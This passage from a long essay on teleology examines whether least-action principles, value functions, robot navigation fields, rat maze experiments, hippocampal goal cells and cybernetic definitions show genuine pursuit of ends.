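An apple thrown sideways is an even harder case for Wheeler's view. If we throw one from above the atmosphere at nearly eight kilometres a second, it goes round the earth and never gets any closer to the centre. If we drop one from the same place, it falls straight down. Gravity pulls equally on both apples when we release them. Wheeler held that the gravitational system gives the apple its direction and its end, but here the movements differ within the same system because the apples start with different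 velocities.

Every stretch of the orbit makes the action stationary, just as the fall does. So we can't infer from least action that a movement has a place where it would stop.

Wheeler could have counted the apple's velocity as part of the system. This would let him distinguish the two apples, but the remote end would then be whatever follows from the apple's present position and velocity and the forces on it. An apple in orbit would have no remote end.

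### Philosophers who still find purpose in physics

The idea that least action reveals a purpose is much older than Wheeler. Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, who announced the principle in 1744, defined action as mass times speed times distance and held that nature always uses as little of it as possible, which he thought worthy of a wise Creator. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this idea failed on mathematical grounds. For Maupertuis to be right, action had to be something like a budget, nature had to use the minimum every time, and the rule had to cover all physical processes. But Maupertuis had to split his principle into three forms without a common basis. Euler tried to repair it and ended up both affirming and denying that nature is sparing with action.

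The claim that the actual path minimises some quantity was the easiest of these to refute. Hamilton remarked in 1833 that "the quantity pretended to be economized is in fact often lavishly expended". A curved mirror, for example, can send light along the longest of the nearby reflected paths. For a weight bobbing on a spring, the actual path has the least action over short stretches, but over any stretch longer than half an oscillation, some neighbouring path has less.

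The name "least action" may have been part of the trouble. When the principle was about a century and a half old, Gibson complained in *The Principle of Least Action as a Psychological Principle* that philosophers kept applying mechanical laws to the mind if the laws had names like "inertia", "attraction" or "least action". He noted that nobody had tried this with the law of least squares. Decades after Gibson's warning, Wheeler applied such a law to the mind.

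McDonough has probably made the best modern case that the path of light involves purpose. He defends the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that light takes the "most determined" path, the one unique in its ease. Leibniz measured ease by multiplying the path's length by the resistance of the medium. Because the path only has to be unique, it can be the hardest as well as the easiest, so curved mirrors, where light sometimes takes the hardest path, don't refute his view.

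McDonough observes that recent philosophers require very little for something to count as teleological, so as to keep the notion scientific. They generally don't require a mind, since a plant can grow crooked to get more light, and they don't require that the end be good for the thing that reaches it, since a heat-seeking missile blows itself up. But if we require so little, we need a principled reason to deny that a ray of light has purposes, and McDonough thinks nobody has found one.

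One attempt relies on common sense. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined pouring water into one end of a pool while somebody takes a bucketful out of the other and a beaver swims across the middle. The movements of millions of molecules leave the surface flat, yet nobody sees a purpose in them. McDonough replies that Leibniz could accept that the water's behaviour has a teleological explanation, since common sense hasn't been a very good guide to physics.

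Another argument is that a mechanical explanation makes the teleological one redundant. Bennett's example is Stable Lake, in an old volcanic crater. Lilies grow just above the waterline and would die under water, while shellfish live just below it and would die in the air. In wet years the lake spreads, its larger surface loses more water by evaporation, and the lilies survive. In dry years it shrinks and loses less, and the shellfish survive. Bennett says it would be fraudulent to explain this by saying the lake protects its wildlife, because the facts about evaporation explain everything the lake does.

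McDonough answers that an explanation doesn't become fraudulent just because another one is more useful. Action principles are often the more useful ones, since they show a pattern common to many laws. That seems right. The planner on the board of twenty-five squares would also have a complete explanation in terms of its circuits, but we wouldn't conclude that it wasn't going for the sugar.

However, McDonough also suggests that a system's behaviour must respond to its supposed goal, a modest requirement that rules out Stable Lake. If all the lilies and shellfish died, the lake would rise and fall exactly as before. He thinks Leibniz's own examples meet the requirement. A hanging chain takes the shape that puts its weight as low as possible, and if we swap some links for heavier ones, it takes a new shape that does the same.

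The chain does respond, but to the weight of its links, which is a present fact about it. The physicist Ernst Mach, whom Gibson quotes, explained such cases by saying that the chain stops with its weight as low as possible because it can then descend no further. If we take the ball's landing place as its goal, the ball fails McDonough's requirement, because putting a shelf in its way doesn't change its flight up to the shelf.

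Light and the ball always take a stationary path. If we change the strength of gravity or the depth of the water, the path changes to one that is stationary under the new conditions. So if least action has a goal, it would have to be stationarity. Glick reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that both ends of the path are premises of the explanation, so we are only asking why light that went from A to B took the path it did. B needn't be special. A purpose here would belong to the whole history of the system rather than to any later state, and it is hard to see what would be good about a stationary action.

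Glick doesn't think this makes the principle a mere trick of calculation. It survived the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, which impressed Max Planck, and Glick takes this as a sign that the principle may limit what the laws of motion can be. It would then explain things as the conservation of energy does, by ruling out some histories, without being a cause or a purpose. He also points out that we can derive the local equation from the action principle and the principle from the equation, so the derivations alone don't show which explains the other.

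Quantum theory offers an answer to Feynman's question about smelling the paths, and the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that it completely removes the appearance of purpose. In Feynman's version of the theory, every path from A to B contributes something like an arrow, whose direction depends on the path's action. We add the arrows to find the probability that the system reaches B. For anything as big as a ball, the arrows turn very fast as the path varies. Raising the ball's highest point by one millimetre changes the action by only about a millionth of a joule-second, but that turns the arrow about 2 × 10²⁷ times. The arrows of neighbouring paths therefore cancel, except near the path where the action is stationary, because there the action hardly changes from one path to the next.

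Glick is not convinced that this gives us a mechanism. The paths run through an abstract space, in which each point stands for a whole arrangement of the system, so they don't interfere the way ripples in a pond do. He may be right, but the sum doesn't favour B either, because we can do the same calculation for every place where the system might turn up.

As Glick says, the mathematical equivalence isn't enough to refute the teleologists, though it is often the first objection people raise. The better objection is that the end point plays no special part in the ball's flight, although Wheeler's argument depends on it playing one.

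### A slope that leads to a distant goal

Wheeler may still have been right that a distant end can be present in a field. *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature* (2012) traces the old puzzle about final causes to a confusion between two quantities, both called action. One links a starting position to a later position. The other, the Hamilton–Jacobi action, has a value at every point in space and depends on an initial action. In standard mechanics, its gradient at a point gives the momentum of a particle there. This field carries information forward from the start, but we can also build one that carries information back from a goal.

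A strip has five cells. The fifth is the goal and holds the number 1, while the others start at 0. In each sweep, we replace the number in every cell except the goal with 0.9 times the larger of its neighbours' numbers from before the sweep. The first cell has only one neighbour, so we use that neighbour's number.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
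| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 4 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further sweeps don't change the numbers. A mover that always steps to the neighbour with the larger number will now reach the goal from any cell, although it never looks more than one cell ahead. The number in cell 1, 0.656, is 0.9 to the fourth power because the goal is four steps away. Each cell exchanged numbers only with its neighbours. The rise in the numbers toward the goal resembles the goal gradient that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed for rats in mazes.

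The finished row is a *value function*, which assigns each state the return expected from it under a given policy, here the best one. The return is the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount* of 0.9 makes the goal worth a tenth less for each step it is away. Without it, all five cells would end up at 1, and the mover would have no increase in value to follow.

The numbers stop changing when they satisfy an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

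*V*(*s*) = max [*r* + *γV*(*s*′)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the present state (not potential energy, as it was for the ball), *r* is the reward for the next step, *s*′ is the state the step leads to and *γ* is the discount. "Max" means we choose the step that makes the total largest. On the strip there are no rewards along the way and we have fixed the goal at 1, so every other cell's value is 0.9 times that of its better neighbour. Bellman reasoned, much as James Bernoulli had, that after the first step of a best route, the rest must be the best route from there.

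The Bellman equation is a local condition that the best whole route satisfies, just as the Euler–Lagrange equation is a local condition that a stationary whole path satisfies. The ball's equation is the same wherever the ball lands, but the numbers on the strip depend on the goal. If we make the goal worth 2, every number doubles, and if we move the goal, the slope eventually reverses.

If we move the goal to cell 1 after the numbers have settled, a mover on cell 4 doesn't turn round at once. The number to its east is still 1, so if it steps now, it goes the wrong way. After the first and second sweeps, the numbers on either side of cell 4 are equal. The numbers lead west from every cell only after the third sweep. Until then, the mover is responding to where the goal used to be. So the end that directs the mover is present on the strip only through these numbers, and somebody or something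 has to keep them up to date.

A slope of this kind can guide a mover to its goal even when the route first leads away from it. On the board of twenty-five squares, two low walls trapped the scent-follower on D4. If we spread numbers from the sugar as we did on the strip, but only between squares that no wall separates, D4 gets 0.656, while C4 to the west and D3 to the south each get 0.729. A mover that starts on D4 steps straight out, away from the sugar, and then goes round the walls to reach it.

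This mover passes James's test by comparing neighbouring squares, without a map or a plan. The scent-follower also compared neighbouring squares. It failed because the scent carried no information about the walls, not because it relied on local causes.

### Robots behind walls

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to steer robots with artificial fields. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986), Oussama Khatib had the goal pull on the robot and each obstacle push it away. The pushes act only at short range and grow very strong close to a surface. The robot moves according to the sum of the forces at its current position. This takes so little calculation that the robot can do it while moving and react quickly to obstacles.

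If a U-shaped wall stands between the robot and the goal, with its open side toward the robot, the goal pulls the robot into the U. If the pull has a strength of 4 and the closed end pushes back with a strength of 1 divided by the square of the distance in metres, the two forces cancel half a metre from the closed end, and the robot stops there. If it drifts to either side, the arm on that side pushes it back. Lewin's girl in the horseshoe-shaped fence was in the same position before she noticed the opening. A single round post wouldn't hold the robot like this, because after the smallest drift to one side, the post would push it further round.

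In Khatib's method, the strong push near a surface keeps the robot off the obstacles, as long as its motors can supply the force. The method doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, even when there is an easy way round.

In *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation* (1990), Christopher Connolly and colleagues removed the traps by using *harmonic functions*, in which the value at each free point is the average of the values around it. The goal is fixed at 0 and the obstacles at 1, and the robot moves downhill. If the first cell of the five-cell strip is an obstacle and the fifth is the goal, the values are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. On any floor plan, no free cell can be lower than all its neighbours, because an average can't be lower than everything that goes into it. The robot therefore can't get stuck in a hollow before it reaches the goal.

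There can still be *saddle points*, which are like mountain passes. The ground there is level but falls away on two sides, so a slight nudge gets the robot moving again. The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal from almost any starting point that has an open route to it, provided the computer has worked out the slope accurately enough. That can be hard, because along a corridor a metre wide, the difference from the walls' value of 1 shrinks by a factor of about twenty-three with every metre from the goal. Ten metres along, it is too small for many computers to handle reliably.

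In *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek built *navigation functions*, which have a single lowest point, at the goal, and the same highest value along the edge of every obstacle. If damping drains the robot's energy and it doesn't start too fast, it will reach the goal without touching anything from all starting points except a set that a random start has zero probability of landing in. Rimon and Koditschek gave a formula for rooms with round obstacles, with one constant that has to be large enough, and then stretched it to fit more complicated shapes. The exceptions are unavoidable because every separate obstacle forces any smooth function of this kind to have at least one saddle point, where some paths end.

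On a grid, the Bellman numbers work slightly better. Once they stop changing, a mover that follows them from any cell connected to the goal will reach it by a shortest route. If two neighbours tie, the mover can go to either.

Khatib's robot needs only the positions of the goal and nearby surfaces. The stronger guarantees require the whole floor plan before the robot starts. If a door on the route closes afterwards, the slope still leads the robot to that door until someone recalculates the slope.

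## How can an experiment tell pursuit of an end from a chain of local responses?

A robot on a computed slope reaches a distant goal by reacting only to the numbers next to it. An animal might likewise find its food through a series of learned reactions to whatever is in front of it. In the early twentieth century, many American psychologists assumed all behaviour worked this way. In *The Hormic Psychology*, McDougall complained that they had been blind to goal-seeking, which he thought was the most characteristic feature of human and animal activity.

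Köhler illustrated the dispute with a person sitting too close to a hot radiator. The person feels uneasy, feels an urge to move away, and then moves. If these events follow one another only because the sequence has brought relief before, then counting from one to twenty-six would have become just as natural a response to heat if counting had brought relief. Köhler thought instead that heat on one side of the body directly produces a tendency to move away from it.

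Both theories predict that the person will move away from the radiator, so seeing this happen won't show which theory is right. An experimenter needs a situation in which the learned response differs from the movement that would achieve the end.

### Round the fence

Köhler had already tried detours on Tenerife, where he studied chimpanzees during the First World War. In *The Mentality of Apes*, he described putting food in plain sight behind a fence, so that an animal had to turn away from the food to get it. Hens mostly dashed back and forth in front of the fence, and got round it only if a dash happened to take them past the end. When Köhler threw food well beyond the fence, a dog turned and ran to it in one smooth curve. But when he dropped the food just behind the fence, she stood pushing at it with her nose. A girl of fifteen months first pressed against the fence, then looked along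 it, laughed and trotted round the end.

Köhler relied heavily on the smoothness of an animal's run to judge whether it had seen the way round a fence. An animal that gets round by chance makes a jumble of movements, a few of which turn out to be useful, whereas one that has seen the way sets off and keeps going. Smoothness is a sensible thing to look for, but he was describing a handful of animals whose histories he mostly didn't know. A grown dog has probably run round plenty of fences, so even a smooth run could be an old habit.

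In his 1929 book, Köhler described an ape that was reaching for a banana with a stick when a side branch of the stick caught on the bars of its cage. The ape pushed hard a few times, pulled the stick back in and furiously bit the branch. We would expect this if the ape had understood that the branch was in the way, but an angry ape might also bite whatever it is holding.

### How a chain of habits can look like attraction

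The psychologist Clark Hull tried to explain goal-seeking by habits alone. In *The Goal Gradient Hypothesis and Maze Learning* (1932), he proposed that food strengthens all the responses that led up to it. The effect falls off with distance from the food, steeply at first and then more gently.

Suppose that a habit's strength is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the food, including the step itself. (These numbers are invented, but the curve has the right general shape.) A rat stands at a fork, with food three steps away on the left and six on the right. On its early runs it tries both sides. The left turn ends up with a strength of 1/3 and the right turn with 1/6, so the rat comes to turn left. The sight of the new spot then sets off the next habit, which has a strength of 1/2, and the last habit has a strength of 1. If stronger habits produce faster movements, the rat also speeds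 up as it approaches. Every step is a response to the place where the rat already is, even though the food seems to be pulling it in harder and harder.

Hull's idea also implies that rats should stop entering the blind alleys near the food before they stop entering those near the start. Suppose that going into a blind alley and coming out again adds two steps. One step from the food, the right way has a strength of 1 and the blind alley 1/3. Five steps from the food, the strengths are 1/5 and 1/7, a much smaller difference. Experimenters had found, with exceptions, that rats do stop entering the blind alleys in this order.

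In 1938 Hull addressed Lewin's subject in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Applied to Some "Field-Force" Problems in the Behavior of Young Children*. His explanation starts from the many ways a small child has already learned of reaching things. The direct way is normally the shortest, so it becomes the strongest habit. If a fence blocks it, each failure weakens that habit, until a roundabout one is stronger and the child sets off round the fence.

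Under the same invented rule, if a toy is two steps away through the fence and ten steps away round it, the direct habit has a strength of 1/2 and the detour habit 1/10. If each failure removes a quarter of the direct habit's remaining strength, the child turns away after six failures. If the toy is eight steps away through the fence and sixteen round it, the strengths are 1/8 and 1/16, and the child turns away after three. The child stays at the fence longer when the toy is near, just as Köhler's dog stayed at the wire with food behind it. Lewin had expected the same thing from a strong attraction, so the delay doesn't help us choose between a field and a set of habits.

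The two explanations predict different behavior when the animal's habits don't fit its new circumstances. If training has rewarded only one winding route to the food, a rat that follows a chain of habits has no reason to prefer a straight path it has never used. And if the food has become disgusting to the rat since its last run, it should still run the old route as before, because its habits depend only on how strongly the food reinforced them in the past.

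### The sunburst maze

Edward Tolman and his colleagues Ritchie and Kalish tested rats with new straight paths in 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a central platform and follow a long runway, with several right-angled turns, to a reward. The only light in the room came from a desk lamp behind the reward. After each rat had made five runs, the experimenters removed the reward box, blocked the runway a short distance from the platform and added eighteen straight paths radiating from the platform. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the reward had been.

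Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that a rat that had learned only which responses led to food would probably take path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route. A rat that knew where the food was should take path 6. Of the 53 rats in the final count, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6. Path 1 came next, with nine rats. Only twelve of the paths counted, so random choice would have put four or five rats on each.

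Tolman concluded that the rats had learned something like a map. The phrase "cognitive map", from his 1948 review, became famous, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that later psychologists have read their own theories of mental representation into it.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 36 per cent. The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose. They all tried the blocked runway first, then went round the edge of the platform and tried more than one path partway before choosing. The room was too small for all the paths to be full length, so the six leftmost were shorter, and a rat that ran down one of these had its second choice recorded instead. The lamp may be the most serious problem. It was shining near the end of path 6 during the test, so a rat that simply ran toward the light would have chosen the same path as a rat with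 a map.

The result has also been hard to repeat. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's, and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. In 32 per cent they favoured the paths beside the original route, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. One of the successes involved just four blind rats. Duvelle and Grieves examined differences in scoring, strain, age and sex, and found nothing that fully explains why Tolman's rats did so well.

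People don't do much better than rats on this test. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put volunteers in a virtual copy of the maze. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, the volunteers did not choose the most direct corridor. In three further virtual experiments, *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* found that people either followed the route they had learned or headed for the light. But people plainly can pursue an end they can't see, so failing this test is weak evidence that rats lack that ability.

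In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) gave eight rats 110 training runs through a series of four square boxes joined by alleys, then blocked the route and offered a shortcut. The rats failed to choose it. In a later experiment with eleven new rats, only those that had already explored the shortcut without any reward used it. These results count against the idea that rats can work out a new route from a map, but the later one is also hard for Hull's theory to explain, because no food had strengthened the habit of going that way.

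Tolman may still have been right about some animals. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (2024), mice learned to find food hidden in one of a hundred holes. After learning two food sites, they took a direct path from one to the other. The mice didn't need landmarks to find the food, so the objection about the lamp doesn't apply.

### Places and turns

A simpler, cross-shaped maze can test whether a rat has learned a place or a turn. UTEP's *Edward Tolman* describes this maze and the sunburst as two ways of testing the difference. If the food is at the end of the east arm, a rat that starts from the south must turn right to reach it. If the rat then starts from the north, a right turn takes it west, away from the food, so it must turn left.

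In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a maze of this kind in a second experiment. Eight rats always found food in the same place, whichever end they started from. Another eight always found it after the same turn, so its location depended on where they started. All the rats in the place group learned within eight runs, while five in the turn group still hadn't learned after seventy-two.

Other laboratories sometimes found the opposite, and in 1957 Frank Restle concluded that the question had no single answer. Rats use whatever cues the maze provides, and a room full of visible landmarks makes places easier to learn. The amount of training matters too. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food from one arm of a cross-shaped maze, then tested them from the opposite arm. After a week of training, most went to the place where the food had been. After another week, most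 repeated the turn they had made in training, which took them to the wrong arm.

Packard and McGaugh also injected some rats with a local anaesthetic that silenced the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, just before the second test. Those rats went to the right place. So the extra training had added a habit that usually overrode what the rats knew about the place, without erasing that knowledge. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) reports that people and trained artificial agents also use a mixture of strategies, steering partly by the goal's direction and partly by knowing which place leads to which.

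A rat can go to a place without pursuing an end. It might head for the east arm because food has strengthened its habit of approaching the window on that side. To rule this out, we have to change the food and keep the window the same.

### When the food becomes disgusting

*Outcome devaluation* makes the result of an action less attractive without retraining the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and got another kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then took away the chance to press and made the rats ill with lithium chloride after they had eaten one of the two kinds. Some rats learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for, and others the free ones. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced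 pellets.

The rats that now disliked their earned pellets pressed less than those that disliked the free ones. The rats got no pellets in the final test, so they can't have learned during it to press less by tasting a disgusting one. Hull's theory could easily have explained such learning. Both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike something they had eaten in the same apparatus, so general sickness or fear of the box should have affected them equally.

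The rats must have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is nasty, because they had never experienced a press followed by a nasty pellet. An expectation of the pellet was therefore helping to guide the pressing. The expectation was present when the rat stood at the lever, although the pellet was never going to arrive. McDougall had described foresight in this way, writing that what acts in the present is "not the future event foreseen, but the foreseeing of it".

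More training can change the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats whose presses had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats whose presses had earned 500 kept pressing as before. Psychologists call the second kind of behaviour a *habit* in a strict sense, meaning that it no longer depends on the outcome's current value. The finding is less well established in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training did not make people insensitive to devaluation.

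A mover that follows a stored value function would also fail the test. Until something updates those values, it will run straight to food that it then refuses to eat.

Hull's 1931 work offers a possible reply. He suggested that fragments of eating, such as chewing and salivating, begin to occur earlier and earlier in the chain, and that the sensations they produce help to trigger the next response. If illness changes how a rat reacts to a pellet, it may also change these fragments and so weaken the pressing. This could well explain the result, but it assumes that something in the rat stands in for the pellet before the rat presses, and Tolman would have called that an expectation.

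### Arrows toward the goal

Lever-press experiments show that an expected food can guide an action, but pressing a lever doesn't require moving toward a distant place. To find out how such a place could fix the direction of a movement, neuroscientists have recorded the activity of cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Many of these are *place cells*, which are most active when the animal is in one particular spot.

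Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in five rats on a "honeycomb" maze of sixty-one hexagonal platforms that move up and down separately. A rat waits on one raised platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto one of them. It repeats this until it reaches the goal platform, where it gets honey-flavoured corn flakes. While waiting, the rat turns and looks around, so the experimenters could record each cell when the rat faced away from the goal as well as toward it. They also wiped the maze with alcohol and rotated it every four runs to stop rats from following scent trails.

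Of 456 place cells, 142 also responded to the rat's direction relative to some fixed point. For a typical one of these cells, we can draw an arrow at each place showing the average direction the rat faced when the cell fired. The arrows converge on a point, which Ormond and O'Keefe called a *convergence sink*. Different cells had different sinks, scattered on and off the maze, but in four of the five rats the sinks were densest around the goal. When Ormond and O'Keefe combined the cells, the arrows for each rat converged close to the goal.

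A rat could use this to choose a platform. The cells as a group fired most when the rat faced the goal and less the farther it turned away. If one platform lies 30 degrees from the direction of the goal and the other 90 degrees, the rat only has to choose the one that produces more firing when it faces it. It would be comparing two present signals, as the scent-follower does on the board of twenty-five squares, but this field depends on the rat's memory, since no scent or light comes from the goal.

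The experimenters then moved the goal. Four rats learned the new location within one session, and their sinks gathered around it. Most of this change came from new sinks replacing old ones, but 28 cells had sinks both before and after the move, and 64 per cent of those sinks shifted toward the new goal. The fifth rat kept going to the old platform and took several days to learn the new one, by which time its sinks had gathered there too. The arrows, like the numbers on the five-cell strip, pointed to the new goal only after something had updated them.

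Ormond and O'Keefe also found that the cells fired less toward the goal before a wrong choice, even before the two platforms had risen. This is a correlation, however, and they noted that the rats spent more of that time looking away from the goal, so distraction might explain both the change in firing and the wrong choice. The maze also never required a rat to move away from the goal to reach it, because at least one of the two platforms was always closer to the goal than the rat was. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows would lead a rat around a U-shaped fence or straight into it.

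Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, looked again at the same five rats and reached a rather different view of the sinks. The hippocampus has a rhythm of about six to twelve cycles a second. Within each cycle, place cells fire in a sequence that traces a short path outward from near the rat's position. Across more than 137,000 sweeps, the direction tended toward the goal, regardless of which way the rat was facing or moving. The sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices. They did not predict the direction of the rat's next movement, so they probably didn't just reflect a step it was about to take. The rats made more errors far from the goal, but Yu and colleagues found no other significant difference between the rats' behaviour while waiting before right choices and before wrong ones, which makes distraction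 a less likely explanation of their result.

Four rats in a different maze alternated between returning to a fixed "home" well and searching for water or food at random wells. Sweeps pointed toward home more strongly when the rats were returning there, so the effect depended on the task and not only on where the well was.

Yu and colleagues built a model in which a signal for the goal's direction enters the network from elsewhere in the brain. The model produced goal-directed sweeps and, without being tuned to do so, cells with convergence sinks clustered near the goal. The sinks may therefore be a by-product of the sweeps rather than the means by which the rat chooses a platform, as Ormond and O'Keefe suggested. In the recordings, cells tuned to the goal's direction were no more active during sweeps toward the goal than during other sweeps, which also suggests that the sweeps depend on the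 timing of activity across the whole group of cells.

If so, the goal signal may reach the hippocampus from the front of the brain, as *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) suggests. Nine rats ran along a track with ten water wells, and the experimenters changed which well was the middle goal between blocks of runs. The same region of the hippocampus carried information about the current goal largely separately from information about place. When the experimenters silenced the nucleus reuniens, a relay between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, the goal information weakened.

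Bats also have goal cells. *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (2026) reports that some of their hippocampal cells respond to a goal's direction and distance, and that this activity fades within ten to fifteen minutes after the goal is moved. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025), however, found no crowding of activity around the goal in two regions closely connected to the hippocampus. It also notes that place cells tend to crowd around a goal when animals repeat the same few paths, but not when they have to keep planning new ones. Crowding may therefore have more to do with familiar routes than with the goal itself.

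Ormond and O'Keefe moved the corn flakes but didn't make the rats averse to them. An experimenter could feed a rat the flakes in its home cage, make it ill, and then return it to the maze for a first run with no food. If the arrows still converged on the old platform while the rat stayed where it was or wandered off, they would mark a remembered place. If they dispersed before the rat had revisited the platform, they would also depend on whether it still wanted to go there.

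## What separates a homing torpedo from a ball in a bowl?

Neuroscientists study a rat's brain to find what keeps the rat pointed at its goal. During and after the Second World War, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness only by how a system's states change when its surroundings change, without looking inside the system, so that a single definition could cover a rat, a kidney and a torpedo. Most of them also wanted the definition to exclude a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, which proved surprisingly difficult.

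### Steering by the error

The best-known early attempt is a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at an object's inputs (the outside events that change it) and its outputs (the changes it makes in its surroundings). They called behaviour *active* if the object supplies the energy for its output and *passive* if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. In their scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it works by *negative feedback*. In negative feedback, the error (the gap between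 the object's present state and the goal) controls what the object does next, so as to reduce the gap.

Suppose a torpedo steers by listening for a ship's propellers, and its nose points 8 degrees too far to the right. Every second, it turns back by a fixed multiple of the error it hears. A negative error means it now points too far to the left.

| Size of each correction | Start | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
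|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One and a half times the error | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Two and a half times the error | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

With the largest corrections, the torpedo swings wider and wider and misses the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of people with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a person shows no obvious problem at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movements.

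An attractor need not be a goal, as with the scent-follower stuck on D4. The patient is obviously trying to drink, but the glass doesn't settle at the mouth, so in this case the goal is not an attractor.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 account in 1950. He argued that if behaviour is purposeful whenever we may interpret it as directed to a final condition, almost anything will qualify. A clock that runs down, for example, reaches the final condition of having stopped. He also thought the account left out some real purposes, since people look for things that don't exist and so can't send them signals. In his view, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to him in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

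The feedback requirement excludes the clock that stops at four o'clock, because it doesn't compensate if we push its hands back to two. Requiring desires and beliefs would exclude torpedoes and kidneys by definition, so it wouldn't help explain what they have in common with people who want things.

### When the response fits the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff's definition, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), does not require feedback. Sommerhoff noticed that when an action fits its circumstances, something earlier usually influenced both. Call this earlier condition *c*, and suppose that it can take any value in some range. It affects the response *R* and the circumstance *E*, which occur together at a later time. The goal-state *G* comes later still. Sommerhoff called the response and the circumstance *directively correlated* with respect to *G* if:

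- different values of *c* produce different responses and different circumstances;
- for every value of *c* in the range, *R*(*c*) together with *E*(*c*) leads to *G*;
- if *c* and *c*′ are different, *R*(*c*) together with *E*(*c*′) does not lead to *G*.

Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo with no listening device at a ship that is about to cross in front of it. The torpedo takes 100 seconds to reach the ship's track. The ship may be travelling at 5, 8 or 10 metres a second, so by then it will have gone 500, 800 or 1,000 metres. An aiming device measures the ship's speed and points the torpedo at the right place, so the torpedo hits in all three cases. If the torpedo is aimed for a speed of 5 metres a second but the ship is doing 8, it passes 300 metres behind the ship.

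Here *c* is the ship's speed at launch, *R* is the torpedo's course, *E* is the ship's movement and *G* is the hit. The hit doesn't have to influence the aim, because the ship's earlier speed accounts for both the aim and where the ship will be. The third condition excludes cases where the response makes no difference. If the warhead were so powerful that it would sink the ship from anywhere, the aim wouldn't need to match the speed.

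Sommerhoff treated directive correlation as a matter of degree that depends on the range of *c*. An aiming device that works for any speed up to 20 metres a second has more directive correlation than one that works for only three speeds. His definition also covers a snake that strikes at a frog without using any signals during the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.

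The philosopher Richard Braithwaite focused on the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal, first in a 1947 paper and then in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). We fix the system, its starting state and the goal, then list all the surrounding conditions under which the system would get there. Braithwaite called this list the *variancy*, and called the system plastic if the variancy has more than one member. His "plasticity" therefore covers obstacles met on the way as well as different starting points.

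On the open board of twenty-five squares, the scent-follower goes east from A1 to E1 and then north to the sugar on E5. It takes the same route if there are walls on the north and east sides of D4, because it never enters D4. But if there is a wall between E2 and E3, it gets stuck on E2. The planner reaches the sugar in all three cases, so its variancy is larger.

Braithwaite thought that we can often learn a system's variancy from experience without knowing how the system works. We can then predict that the system will reach its goal if we expect conditions within that variancy. James's frog is predictable in this way. However, we can learn very little about causes from plasticity alone. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, even uses Braithwaite's concept to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would say does not exist.

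### Nagel's conditions and a thermostat

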